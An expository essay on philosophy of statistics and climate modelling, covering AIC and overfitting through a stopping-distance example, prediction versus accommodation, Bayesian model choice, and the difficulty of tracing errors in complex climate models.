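A driving instructor wants to predict how far cars travel before they stop. Physics implies a quadratic curve, because the distance covered while the driver reacts grows with speed and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. The instructor measures *n* stops at speeds spread between 30 and 100 km/h. Suppose individual stops are normally distributed around the true curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The true curve bends only a little over these speeds, and the best straight line differs from it by 2 metres (the square root of the average squared difference). The instructor fits a line and a quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², to the measurements and uses each to predict new stops at the same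 speeds.

The new stops vary by 10 metres in a way that no curve can predict, which adds 10², or 100, to the average squared error. The instructor also has to estimate the parameters from noisy data. If there were only one parameter, such as an overall average, its expected squared error would be 100/*n*, and each further parameter adds the same amount. The line has two parameters and the quadratic three. Finally, the line has the wrong shape, which adds 2², or 4. The expected squared errors on new data are therefore

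line: 100(1 + 2/*n*) + 4

quadratic: 100(1 + 3/*n*).

On the old data, 2/*n* and 3/*n* are subtracted instead of added, because fitting moved each curve towards the noise in those stops.

| Stops measured | Line, old data | Quadratic, old data | Line, new data | Quadratic, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 70 | 124 | 130 |
| 25 | 96 | 88 | 112 | 112 |
| 100 | 102 | 97 | 106 | 103 |

The quadratic always fits the old data better. With ten stops, it predicts new ones worse, because estimating a third parameter adds 10 to the prediction error and getting the shape right removes only 4. With 25 stops, estimating the parameter also adds 4, so the two models predict equally well. With 100, it adds only 1, so the quadratic predicts better.

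These are averages over many possible samples. In a single sample of ten stops, the line has only about a 53 per cent chance of predicting better than the quadratic. It does better on average largely because the fitted quadratic sometimes bends much too far.

### Akaike's criterion

The instructor doesn't know that the best line misses by 2 metres, and so cannot use these formulas to choose. In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy from the old data alone:

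estimated predictive accuracy of *M* = log Pr(data | L(*M*)) − *k*.

Here L(*M*) is the fitted model, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and the logarithm is natural. The first term measures fit, and the second penalizes complexity. The *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC, is the rule of choosing the model with the highest score.

The table shows why the penalty has this size. With ten stops, the line's error rises by 40 between the old data and the new, and the quadratic's by 60, which is 20 for each parameter. In general the rise is 200/*n* per parameter. Half of it comes from error in estimating the parameter, and half from the old fit looking better than it should have. Forster explains that an ordinary measure of fit uses each observation twice, first to choose the curve and then to judge it. When the noise level is known, multiplying a squared error by *n* and dividing by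 200 puts it on the scale of log-probabilities, so the rise per parameter becomes exactly 1.

Sober lists three assumptions behind Akaike's theorem. First, the gap between a fitted model and the truth is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler distance*, which compares the probabilities each gives to possible data. Second, new data come from the same source as the old, with the same true curve and the same way of choosing the conditions of measurement. Third, over many repetitions of the study, the estimates of each parameter would follow a bell curve. In general the theorem holds only approximately, for large samples. In the instructor's case the penalty is exactly right on average even for ten stops, because the noise follows a bell curve of known width.

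"On average" matters here too, since a single sample can mislead. The quadratic has one more parameter than the line, so AIC picks it only if its log-probability is higher by more than 1. This means that changing from the line to the quadratic must reduce the total squared error on the old data by more than 200. The reduction is

100 × (√(*n*/25) + *Z*)²,

where *Z* is a chance quantity that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square root comes from the real bend in the curve, which contributes 4 for each of *n* stops, or 4*n*/100 = *n*/25 when measured against the noise. The average reduction is 100 + 4*n*. That is 140 for ten stops, 200 for 25 and 500 for 100.

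With ten stops, √(*n*/25) is 0.63, so the reduction exceeds 200 only if *Z* is above 0.78 or below −2.05, which happens in about 24 per cent of samples. With 100 stops, the square root is 2, and AIC picks the quadratic if *Z* is above −0.59 or, very rarely, below −3.41, which happens in about 72 per cent of samples.

AIC does less well with ten stops than these figures suggest. It picks the quadratic only when chance has changed the apparent bend by at least 0.78. The line errs by only 0.63, the size of the real bend it leaves out, so it would have predicted better in every one of those samples. An instructor who follows AIC with ten stops has an expected squared error of about 129, which is hardly better than always using the quadratic. With 100 stops the figure is just under 104, close to the best available. The case for the line with ten stops rests on the two formulas, and AIC is only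 a rough way of finding out from the data that the line predicts better.

### In what sense is the line less accurate?

The straight-line model is false, because the true curve is not a straight line, and it fits the data in hand worse than the quadratic does. But with ten stops, it predicts more accurately. The fitted line is even closer to the true curve on average, with a mean squared distance of 24 compared with 30 for the fitted quadratic, after we subtract the 100 in squared error that no curve can avoid.

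The quadratic family contains the true curve, but with ten measurements the instructor cannot tell which member it is. Someone who knew would have an expected error of 100, lower than any rival's. Sober argues that seeking truth and seeking accurate predictions are the same for single curves, but not for families with adjustable parameters. He is replying to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had suggested that the two are the same because true theories predict best. Sober sums up his view as "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models", where instrumentalism means judging theories by their predictions and realism by their truth.

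So the instructor can use the line to predict stopping distances and still believe that the true curve is a quadratic. Sober interprets a dispute about basketball in the same way. Players and fans believe in "hot hands", periods when a player is more likely than usual to score. A statistical study of professional games could not reject the hypothesis that each player's chance of scoring stays constant all season, and it called the belief in hot hands an illusion. Sober thinks this hypothesis is plainly false, but coaches may still predict better by assuming it, because real changes in a player's form have too many causes for anyone to estimate.

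### Can data support a model built to fit them?

If people can always make a complicated model fit, one might conclude that data never support a model built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this the *null support thesis*. Ronald Giere defended it by arguing that facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it.

The thesis is too strong. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher built the hypothesis about the average from the scores, and they support it about as strongly as anything could. Giere was right that the calculated average was bound to fit the scores, whatever they were, but a false average would not have fitted them. Colin Howson gives a similar case, in which someone estimates the proportion of black tickets in an urn from many draws.

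Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that using data to build a theory is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting. In their example, as the encyclopedia describes it, Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from the whole set. If they arrive at the same theory, the data support it equally. If their theories differ but we can work out both AIC scores, we should compare the scores and ignore who predicted what. Penny's success matters when we don't know the theories or how the scientists built them, because it is then evidence that she did not overfit, whereas Annie might have used a curve with as many parameters as data points.

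The same reasoning fits an example of Patrick Maher's. One person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no obvious pattern, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The first person's list is like a model with 99 adjustable parameters. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference largely disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, as one would expect if the danger is overfitting, because a rule of alternation has almost nothing to adjust.

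*Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* raises the question of whether the errors in the position of Uranus, which Adams and Le Verrier used to work out Neptune, were evidence for the new planet, or whether only Galle's sighting was. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, the errors could be evidence too, because a new planet has only a handful of adjustable quantities, such as its mass and position, and Adams's planet accounted for decades of observations. Vulcan's fit to the data was almost worthless as evidence, because the main fact Vulcan had to explain was a single number, Mercury's unexplained advance per century, and Le Verrier could adjust both Vulcan's mass and its distance from the Sun to produce that number.

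Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. The philosopher John Worrall argues that the fringes support this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. This is close to Glymour's idea that evidence can confirm one hypothesis relative to the rest of a theory.

Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often a record of prediction matters in science. Prediction may also have a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that we have less reason to suspect manipulation when a scientist has accommodated data than when a scientist has predicted them. This is plausible, since a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it, while one who is still building a theory can change the theory to fit the data.

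### Belot's doubt about large samples

Sober has argued that simplicity is relevant to predictive accuracy because AIC estimates predictive accuracy well and takes into account the number of parameters. In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot objects that the proof that AIC estimates well concerns what happens as the data grow without limit, and that such a proof can't show which considerations are relevant.

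Belot begins with a coin that may be biased. The natural rule is to estimate the chance of heads by the proportion of heads so far, which is practically certain to approach the right answer in the end. A second rule does the same after discarding every toss whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth and so on). It is also practically certain to approach the right answer, because primes become rare. Unlike the natural rule, the second rule depends on the order of the tosses. If tails is 0 and heads is 1, it estimates 0.5 for 01010 and 1 for 10010, although both contain two heads in five tosses. If long-run success showed that a rule treats order correctly, the success of both rules would show that order is relevant and also that it is irrelevant.

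Belot then finds a similar rival to AIC in *cross-validation*. The instructor leaves out one stop, fits the model to the others, predicts the missing stop, and repeats this for every stop. The model with the smallest total squared error wins. This method doesn't require counting parameters, yet for a wide class of problems it chooses the same model as AIC once the sample is large enough. By the same kind of argument, then, simplicity would be irrelevant. Belot concludes that its relevance is "not proven".

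The argument from cross-validation is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the number of parameters even though nobody enters that number. When the instructor leaves out a stop, the error in predicting it equals the error at that stop when the curve is fitted to all the stops, divided by 1 − *h*. Here *h* measures how strongly the stop pulls the full fitted curve towards itself. The values of *h* for all the stops add up to the number of parameters, so with ten stops they average 0.2 for the line and 0.3 for the quadratic. Cross-validation therefore increases the quadratic's errors more.

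Belot is right, though, that long-run success does not justify using a method on a small sample. Sober concedes in *Ockham's Razors* that Akaike's theorem does not by itself justify using AIC, because the estimates might vary wildly from sample to sample. With ten stops they do vary a great deal, as the 24 per cent of mistaken choices showed. Belot's objection does not apply to the two formulas for the line and the quadratic, because they are exact for ten stops and not just in the long run.

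### What counts as a parameter?

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure how flexible a model is. AIC treats the curve *y* = *a* + *bx*² as just as simple as a straight line because both have two parameters. The wave *y* = sin(*bx*) has only one, but if *b* is large enough, it can pass close to almost any set of points with *y* between −1 and 1. Akaike's assumption about bell curves fails for such a model, so its AIC score would be meaningless.

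The instructor could also cheat by fitting a quadratic, then defining a new "model" that contains only that curve and declaring that it has no adjustable parameters. The score would then include no penalty, even though the instructor used the data to choose three numbers. A correct count of parameters has to include everything that someone adjusted to fit the data. This complicates Hitchcock and Sober's claim that we can ignore how people built their models once we know the AIC scores, because we may need to know that history to calculate the scores.

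Searching through many possible parameters can also lead a researcher to fit noise. Mayo discusses a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. With so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. When the noise level is known, AIC accepts a useless extra parameter about 16 per cent of the time. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated useless parameters, the chance that AIC accepts at least one is 97 per cent.

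Akaike's theorem also does not apply when a model has at least as many parameters as data points. Forster calls this the paradigm case of overfitting, and regards cross-validation as an improvement partly because it does not need Akaike's assumptions. But some models fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses such cases and points out that they are puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to predict better.

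The instructor could overfit mildly by drawing the fitted line and adding a very narrow spike at each measured speed, so that the curve passes through every point. Between the spikes, the curve predicts exactly as well as the line. It predicts badly at the measured speeds, where its expected squared error is 200, because the noise in the old stops adds to the noise in the new ones. The harm from a close fit therefore depends on which new data the model has to predict.

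### When new data differ from the old

AIC assumes that the source of the data stays the same, but the true curve may change, as it would if the instructor measured stops on dry roads and then had to predict stops on wet ones. The conditions of measurement, such as the range of speeds, may also change. With 100 stops, the line does only slightly worse than the quadratic at speeds up to 100 km/h. But at 130 km/h, the best straight line for the original speeds would underestimate the stopping distance by roughly 20 metres. Somebody who knows the physics of braking would expect this error, though it couldn't be predicted from the line's fit or its AIC score.

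The simpler model's advantage also depends on the facts of the case. If the best straight line missed the true curve by 10 metres, this would add 100 to its expected squared error, and the quadratic would predict better however few stops the instructor had measured. The philosopher John Norton concludes in *Simplicity in Model Selection* that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. This seems right about the instructor, who uses the line because the bend is small compared with the differences between drivers.

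Forster adds that predictive accuracy of this kind leaves out some of the evidence. Kepler's third law says that the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. The usual score for Kepler's model uses only his first two laws, which contain the adjustable parameters, and does not count this agreement between planets. Forster suggests leaving out all the data for one planet and predicting its ratio from the others, which treats the agreement as evidence while still using statistical methods.

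### Bayesian alternatives

Many Bayesians would compare the models by their probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the usual formula:

P(*M* | data) = P(*M*) × P(data | *M*) / P(data).

P(data | *M*) is the average probability of the data across all the curves in the family, weighted by how probable each curve was beforehand. A flexible family contains many curves that fit badly, and these lower the average. The formula therefore penalises needless complexity without a separate rule.

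Every straight line is a quadratic with no bend, so the line can never be more probable than the quadratic. Bayesians usually respond by comparing the line with a quadratic that has *some* bend. Sober objects that they must then say how probable each model and each amount of bend was before the data were collected. The instructor also knows from physics that the curve bends, so the line has probability zero whatever the data. With ten stops, it still predicts better than the fitted quadratic. The instructor needs to know which model will predict well, and can't learn that from the probability that each model is true.

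The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, approximates the average in the formula by subtracting ½ log *n* for each parameter, where AIC subtracts 1. The penalty is 1.15 for ten stops and 2.30 for 100, so BIC picks the quadratic less often than AIC does, in about 20 per cent of samples of ten and 44 per cent of samples of 100. BIC does poorly with 100 stops, because the quadratic is then both true and the better predictor. But if the true curve were straight, AIC would wrongly pick the quadratic in 16 per cent of samples however much data there was. BIC would do so in 13 per cent of samples with ten stops and 3 per cent with 100, and the figure would continue to fall towards zero. This is a reason to use BIC if the aim is to find out whether the curve bends at all, but not if the aim is only to predict.

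Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian methods but reject this way of choosing models. In social science, they say, every model in use is false, so there is little point in calculating which is most probably true. They prefer to fit a model, look for where it doesn't fit the data, and expand it. They first assumed that income made the same difference to how people voted in every American state. Graphs showed that this was wrong, and a larger model showed a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They could use such a large model partly because Bayesian methods use data from other states to help estimate results for states with small samples.

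A similar compromise would help the instructor, even though the line alone predicts better than the quadratic alone. With ten stops, an equal average of the fitted line and the fitted quadratic has an expected squared error of 123.5, slightly lower than the line's 124. The best mixture, about 29 per cent quadratic, has an error of 122.9. Finding it requires knowing roughly how large the bend is, which is the kind of background belief that Bayesians build into a model. But any mixture with less than 57 per cent of the quadratic beats the line.

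### Does an appeal to simplicity concede holism?

Quine held that simplicity helps to settle what logic and observation leave open. Sober uses AIC, as he used his tuberculosis case, to argue that evidence can bear differently on different members of a group of hypotheses. Biologists compare family trees of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, but a tree gives no probability to DNA data without an auxiliary assumption, a model of how DNA changes. They can calculate an AIC score for each combination of tree and model. One tree may score better whichever model they combine it with, while neither model scores consistently better than the other. Biologists then learn something about the tree from the data, but little about the model.

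Since AIC rewards simplicity, a holist may object that Sober relies on something other than evidence after all. *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* gives two replies. First, the justification for AIC depends on empirical assumptions, such as that new data will come from the same source as the old, so the preference for fewer parameters is not just taste or convenience. Second, scientists could instead use cross-validation, which does not use simplicity as a criterion.

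The first reply is better. The size of Akaike's penalty follows from his assumptions, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give simplicity, whereas Quine could offer no general way to weigh simplicity against disturbance to existing beliefs. The second reply is awkward for Sober because Belot uses the same fact about cross-validation to question whether simplicity is relevant to prediction. Sober can answer both critics by saying that the important factor is the error introduced by estimating extra parameters from limited data. Both AIC and cross-validation correct for this error, but only AIC does so by counting parameters.

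Quine might not have objected, since he thought that evidence amounts to choosing beliefs by considerations such as simplicity. Sober's replies don't affect the prediction thesis either. The instructor's preference for the line depends on beliefs about the noise, the size of the bend and the roads on which the next cars will stop, and ten measured distances would not justify it without those beliefs.

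## Models judged by purpose, and simulations whose parts cannot be tested alone

The driving instructor's straight line predicts stops well at up to 100 km/h and badly at 130, so whether it is a good model depends on which speeds it is for. Some philosophers think the same is true of models in general. Ronald Giere held that a model resembles its target only in certain respects and to a certain degree. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, follows Giere and Wendy Parker in asking whether the resemblance is adequate for the purposes of the model's users. An underground railway map, for instance, is good for working out where to change trains, but its distances are too inaccurate for planning a walk.

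### Adequate for what?

Scientists often know that a model is false because they left things out on purpose, so there is little point in testing whether it is true. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, suggest testing a different kind of hypothesis, for example that, for a given path of emissions, a climate model will predict the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree. That hypothesis can be true even though the model is false.

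On Parker's view, a model's adequacy depends not only on how it relates to its target but also on who uses it, by what method, in what circumstances and with what goal. Suppose forecasters use a model to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate for this kind of use if the forecasters are very likely to be right when they use it in their usual way. The same model may be inadequate if they start estimating the state of the sea beforehand by a worse method. If the model gives the right answer once by luck, it is adequate on that occasion but not in general.

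For Quine, a judgement is relative to a body of evidence and a person's other beliefs, so it can change when that person learns something. For Parker, it is relative to a use, so it can change when someone wants to use the model differently, even if nobody has learned anything new. Like closeness to the truth, a model's adequacy for a fixed use does not depend on the evidence, because the forecasters' beliefs about the model do not affect whether it would give the right warnings.

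Deciding whether a model is adequate takes evidence, and Quine's holism applies here too. Forecasters who check the hurricane model against last year's storms assume that the tide gauges worked and that next year's storms will be similar. They also have to decide which evidence is relevant. Steele and Werndl, drawing on Parker, say that past rainfall bears on a model's adequacy for predicting temperature only if scientists understand how changes in the two are related.

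A model may predict well because all its errors are small or because its large errors cancel out, so a large error in one part is not always evidence against the model's adequacy. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists this kind of holism among the obstacles to evaluating models, along with limited observations and models too opaque to follow.

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, think people should judge data by purpose too. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this can work badly when different people produce and use the data, and gives an example from research on microbes. The objection has some force, because someone who compiles a public data set cannot foresee every use of it, and its users may not know enough about how it was made to judge whether it is adequate.

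### A better model with a missing input

Judging models by purpose also explains how a more accurate description can give worse predictions. Suppose a river and a stream each add to the level of a lake every day, and the lake's daily rise is the sum of the two amounts. A warden can measure the river's contribution exactly but has no gauge on the stream. From old records, the warden knows the stream's average daily contribution and that the daily amounts have a variance of 4, so they typically differ from the average by about 2 centimetres. The warden can also guess each day's amount from the clouds over the hills. These guesses are right on average, but their errors have a variance of 9, so they are typically off by about 3 centimetres.

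One model adds the warden's guess to the river's contribution, and the other adds the stream's average. The guess adds 9 to the expected squared error, and the average adds 4. The first model describes the lake better, because the stream does vary from day to day, but without a gauge the warden should prefer the second, cruder model. If the warden had a gauge whose errors had a variance of 1, the first model would predict better, because the stream's term would add 1 to the expected squared error instead of the average's 4.

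The cause is a missing input, not overfitting, since the warden has not estimated any parameters from a small sample. Both amounts belong in the sum, and more old records would help only if they led to better guesses.

The guesses still contain some information. If their errors are unrelated to the true amounts, the warden does best by starting from the average and moving 4/13 of the way towards the guess. This reduces the expected squared error to 36/13, or about 2.8, which is lower than that of either original model.

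The cruder model also relies on the auxiliary assumption that the stream's average has not changed. If someone diverts another stream into it and raises the average by 3 centimetres, a warden who keeps using the old figure will have an expected squared error of 4 + 3², or 13. The unaided guesses would then be better, provided they reflected the added water.

### Why climate models are hard to take apart

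Unlike the warden, climate scientists often do not know which part of their model is causing trouble. Their largest models divide the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, water and energy move between them. According to Lloyd, a box is typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide. Clouds are much smaller, so scientists represent their overall effect with a simplified sub-model called a *parameterization*. A whole model has more than a million lines of code, and Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) reports that no individual scientist fully understands how it works.

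In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that this complexity makes it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to trace a climate model's successes and failures to its parts. Their argument rests on three features of the models, which O'Loughlin sets out in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*.

The first is that the modules interact while the model is running. Clouds affect ocean temperature, which affects evaporation, which affects clouds. The simulated climate is therefore not a sum of results that each module computes separately. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity".

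The second is repeated adjustment. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, gives a simplified example of a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up. Scientists cannot look up its correct value, because it may stand for a mixture of processes, so they choose a value that makes the whole model behave well, for instance one that gives the right amount of cloud over the tropics. But this choice depends on the values they already gave to other parameters, and it may hide errors elsewhere. Programmers also add *kludges*, clumsy repairs that work for the time being. Lenhard once saw chemical engineers build a simulation around commercial software whose code they could not read. They knew the software contained errors, so they altered their own code until the combination gave the expected results.

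The third feature is inherited code. Scientists build new parts to work with the old ones, including the old repairs, and eventually they cannot easily remove a repair without disrupting everything that depends on it. This is *generative entrenchment*, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

Suppose the clouds in a model reflect 2 units too much sunlight and the ice reflects 2 units too little. The errors cancel, so the total reflected sunlight is correct. If scientists then correct only the clouds, the total will be 2 units too low, and anyone who looks only at the total will blame the new clouds, even though they are more accurate than the old ones.

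Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that scientists lack *analytic understanding* of their models, meaning that they cannot tell how much each sub-model contributes to a success or failure. They also predicted that climate science would keep many models with different forecasts, since nobody could identify the faulty parts and replace them. As evidence they cited international projects, beginning in 1989, in which research groups ran their models under the same conditions and compared the results. The organisers had hoped to trace the differences to particular sub-models, but largely had to postpone that work.

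### How this differs from Quine's holism

Quine's holism concerns what statements imply. It applies to the four statements about the heated rod as much as to a climate model, and improving the rod or the pointer would not remove it. Lenhard and Winsberg's claim concerns what people can find out about programs built in a certain way. Lenhard accepts that the holism in such programs comes in degrees and that programmers could in principle prevent much of it by continually tidying their code, but he doubts they will have the time.

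The parts also differ in a way that makes the practical problem worse than Quine's. The statement that the rod is metal has a clear meaning, and someone can check it without heating the rod. But a parameter for moisture uptake may have no meaning outside its model, so there may be nothing to check separately.

In another way it is easier, because scientists can change one line of a program and run it again, whereas Le Verrier could not remove a planet from the solar system to see what Uranus would do. Such an experiment shows which parts of the model a result depends on but, as in the example of the clouds and ice, not which part is false. To find that out, scientists still need observations of the clouds or the ice.

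### Tracing errors to their source

O'Loughlin makes three criticisms of Lenhard and Winsberg. They admit that scientists traced some errors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracing them is impossible. They also do not explain what it would take to know the "extent" of a sub-model's contribution. If no diagnosis could ever be precise enough, no evidence could count against their claim, and they would have had no reason to cite the comparison projects. Finally, those projects involved dozens of models, but the argument is about what happens inside a single model.

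The comparisons may have been difficult for a different reason. The first involved 31 groups whose models differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of each model stayed mostly within the group that built it. A comparison of 31 separately built models cannot follow the "first law of climate modeling" that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1979, which was that anyone who wants to understand cause and effect should make only one change at a time.

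O'Loughlin also describes several successful diagnoses. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues used 15 models to calculate how much heat the oceans must carry. In some of the models, heat went northwards across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, because earlier work had shown that models differed in how clouds affected incoming and outgoing radiation. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds with observed ones, the heat no longer went the wrong way.

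Expectations about the cause can be wrong, however. In 1997 Sengupta and Boyle compared four models that had started from the same code. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation mattered more than their sub-models for rising moist air, although three of them shared such a sub-model and might have been expected to make similar errors. In 2014 Giovanni Pitari and colleagues compared only four models of the effects of spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. They could explain one model's different ozone results, because it alone left out the chemical reactions on the surfaces of the particles.

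These cases refute the claim that scientists can never trace an error to a part of a model. Gleckler's test is particularly good evidence because it used observations of the suspected part, rather than just adjusting that part until the total came right. But it traced the error only to clouds in general and did not show which of the many assumptions about clouds was wrong in each model, so it does less to refute the weaker claim that tracing errors is extremely difficult. O'Loughlin proposes that scientists keep an "error repertoire", a record of past errors, their causes and how people found them, and start with small comparisons like Pitari's.

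### Models that warmed too much

Climate models provide a more recent test of both sides of the dispute. *Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Around 2019, several new models gave values above the range scientists had accepted for decades. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes the resulting dilemma. The models contained sophisticated physics and did well on many tests, but giving them the same weight as other models would have made estimates of future warming much more alarming.

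To find the cause, scientists replaced sub-models one at a time and watched how the sensitivity changed. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, reports that Mark Zelinka and colleagues traced much of the difference to low clouds over the Southern Ocean. O'Loughlin describes how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran one model nearly 300 times to find out why it became too warm when given new emissions data. They also concluded that the clouds were the main cause.

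*Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) points out that the new cloud sub-models seemed more realistic than the old ones, yet led to a less realistic sensitivity. Errors elsewhere may have compensated for errors in the old clouds, as the ice did in the invented example. If so, changing the clouds until the sensitivity looks right might only hide the other errors again.

Compensating errors also make it hard to judge a model's sensitivity, the warming it produces per unit of net heating, by how well it reproduces past warming. Greenhouse gases heat the Earth, while *aerosols*, the small particles in polluted air, mostly cool it. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added 3 units of heating. A model with 1 unit of aerosol cooling and a sensitivity of half a degree per unit gives 1 degree of warming. So does a model with 2 units of cooling and a sensitivity of 1 degree per unit. If greenhouse heating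 later rises to 4 units and people clean up the air completely, the first model predicts 2 degrees of warming and the second predicts 4.

Real models are much more complicated, but the same difficulty arises. Golaz's *ECS > 5 K; a tale of two models* discusses two closely related models with sensitivities above 5 degrees. One of them, CESM2, reproduces the historical temperature record significantly more accurately than the other. A good match with the record therefore does not show that a model's sensitivity is right.

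In January 2026, *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections* reported that the code for CESM2's clouds contained an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles, which may be partly responsible for the model's high sensitivity. Correcting this and related faults made little difference to the model's simulated climate for the twentieth and twenty-first centuries under the one emissions scenario studied. The model agrees well with observations over the historical record, but it makes ice ages too cold and warm periods of the distant past too hot.

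CESM2 may therefore be adequate for predicting the climate of 2080 and inadequate for studying the last ice age. The paper recommends care with simulations that run beyond 2100, and suggests a modified version of the model for the distant past. Parker recommends judging models by purpose in this way. Other scientists had similarly begun to give some of the sensitive models less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other quantities. In *Climate Science*, Parker describes this as part of a move away from "model democracy", the practice of counting every up-to-date model equally.

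The case is evidence against the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but it gives fairly good support to the claim that diagnosis is very difficult, since finding a partial explanation took several years of work on one of the world's most closely studied models. The prediction of lasting disagreement has also held up so far, because the new models' estimates of sensitivity covered a wider range than scientists had come to expect.

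### What agreement between models can show

Comparing different models can also help scientists find out which shared assumptions are responsible for a success. Lloyd's example is a group of 14 models that differ in many details but all include warming by greenhouse gases. In 58 simulations of the twentieth century, they all produced the rise in temperature observed towards the end of the century. Lloyd argues that this supports the "causal core" about greenhouse gases, provided that scientists also have independent evidence for the assumptions that vary. Agreement alone would not be enough, because the models might share a mistake.

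Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, explains how such a comparison can divide credit and blame. Suppose a model reproduces past warming correctly but melts the Arctic summer ice too slowly, as an earlier generation of models did. The failure with the ice may cast doubt on the model's prediction of future warming. Scientists then obtain the same past and future warming from a second model with the same greenhouse physics but different sub-models for ice and clouds. This shows that neither result depended on the first model's treatment of the ice. The failure therefore counts less against the prediction, and the success with past warming counts more strongly in its favour.

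The comparison changes what the existing observations support without adding new ones. It can also have the opposite effect if the assumptions behind the prediction turn out to be responsible for a failure. Scientists may also overlook another assumption that both models share. Lehtinen suggests removing the supposed core to see whether the result disappears.

Lenhard later took a less sceptical position. He and Martin Carrier proposed three standards for judging whether a climate model is reliable: whether it makes striking predictions, especially about data that nobody used to build it; whether scientists have independent reasons to believe in the causes it describes; and whether its results stay the same when everything except the causal core is changed. They think such stability also limits how far holism extends. By these standards, they consider the models reliable for some broad features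 and long-term tendencies of the climate, and for the details of some small-scale processes, but less so for the probabilities of rare events. They add that agreement alone cannot show that the core describes a real cause.

Many philosophers doubt that agreement between climate models about the future is strong evidence, because research groups share ideas and code. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks this lack of independence is the wrong reason for doubt. Suppose each of two models is twice as likely to give a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees if the true value lies in that range as if it does not. If the models are independent, they are four times as likely to agree on that range when the true value is in it as when it is not. If the second model is an exact copy of the first, their agreement is still twice as likely, so lack of independence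 weakens the evidence but does not remove it.

Dethier sees a problem with this, which is that scientists usually want to know *which* range is right. If every model gives a value between 2 and 4.5 degrees, the models agree both that the sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees and that it is between 2 and 5. Scientists cannot use that agreement to choose between the ranges, although they might be able to use the specific values the models give.

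This is a useful correction, but it assumes that a model's sensitivity is more likely to fall in a range if the true value is there. That assumption would be false if scientists adjusted every model until its sensitivity looked acceptable, since the models would then agree whatever the true value was. The recent high values suggest that scientists do not always do this.

### Using the same data to calibrate and to confirm

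Many climate scientists follow the rule that data used to *calibrate* a model, that is, to choose the values of its uncertain parameters, cannot also count as evidence for it. Steele and Werndl argue that this rule, the null support thesis, is wrong, at least for anyone who measures support with probabilities.

They compare two families of models, *y* = *at* + *b* and *y* = *at*² + *b*. In both, *a* and *b* can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 models. Suppose the models in each family are equally probable, and measurements of *y* have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A scientist measures *y* as 3, 5 and 7 when *t* is 1, 2 and 3.

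These data calibrate the first family, because they fit *y* = 2*t* + 1 exactly. If the first family is right, the probability of that model rises from 1/16 to 0.57. The same use of the data also supports the first family over the second. Averaged over each family's 16 models, the probability of the data is about 250 times as high in the first family, because even the best curve in the second, *y* = *t*² + 1, misses one of the points by 3. Both families have two parameters, so the difference isn't due to one being more flexible.

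Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in climate research. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included only human influences with models that also included natural ones, such as volcanoes. They did not know how strongly aerosols cool the Earth, so they tried a range of values. The models that best matched past temperatures all included natural influences and had aerosol cooling in the weaker half of the range. The same temperature record thus helped to estimate the cooling and supported the models with natural influences over those without.

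Worrall's point about sodium light suggests that such data support only the detailed version of a theory, not the general theory. Steele and Werndl reply that this is true if scientists already accept the general theory completely, because it can then gain no more support. If scientists are still comparing it with a rival, the data can favour one over the other, as happens with the two families.

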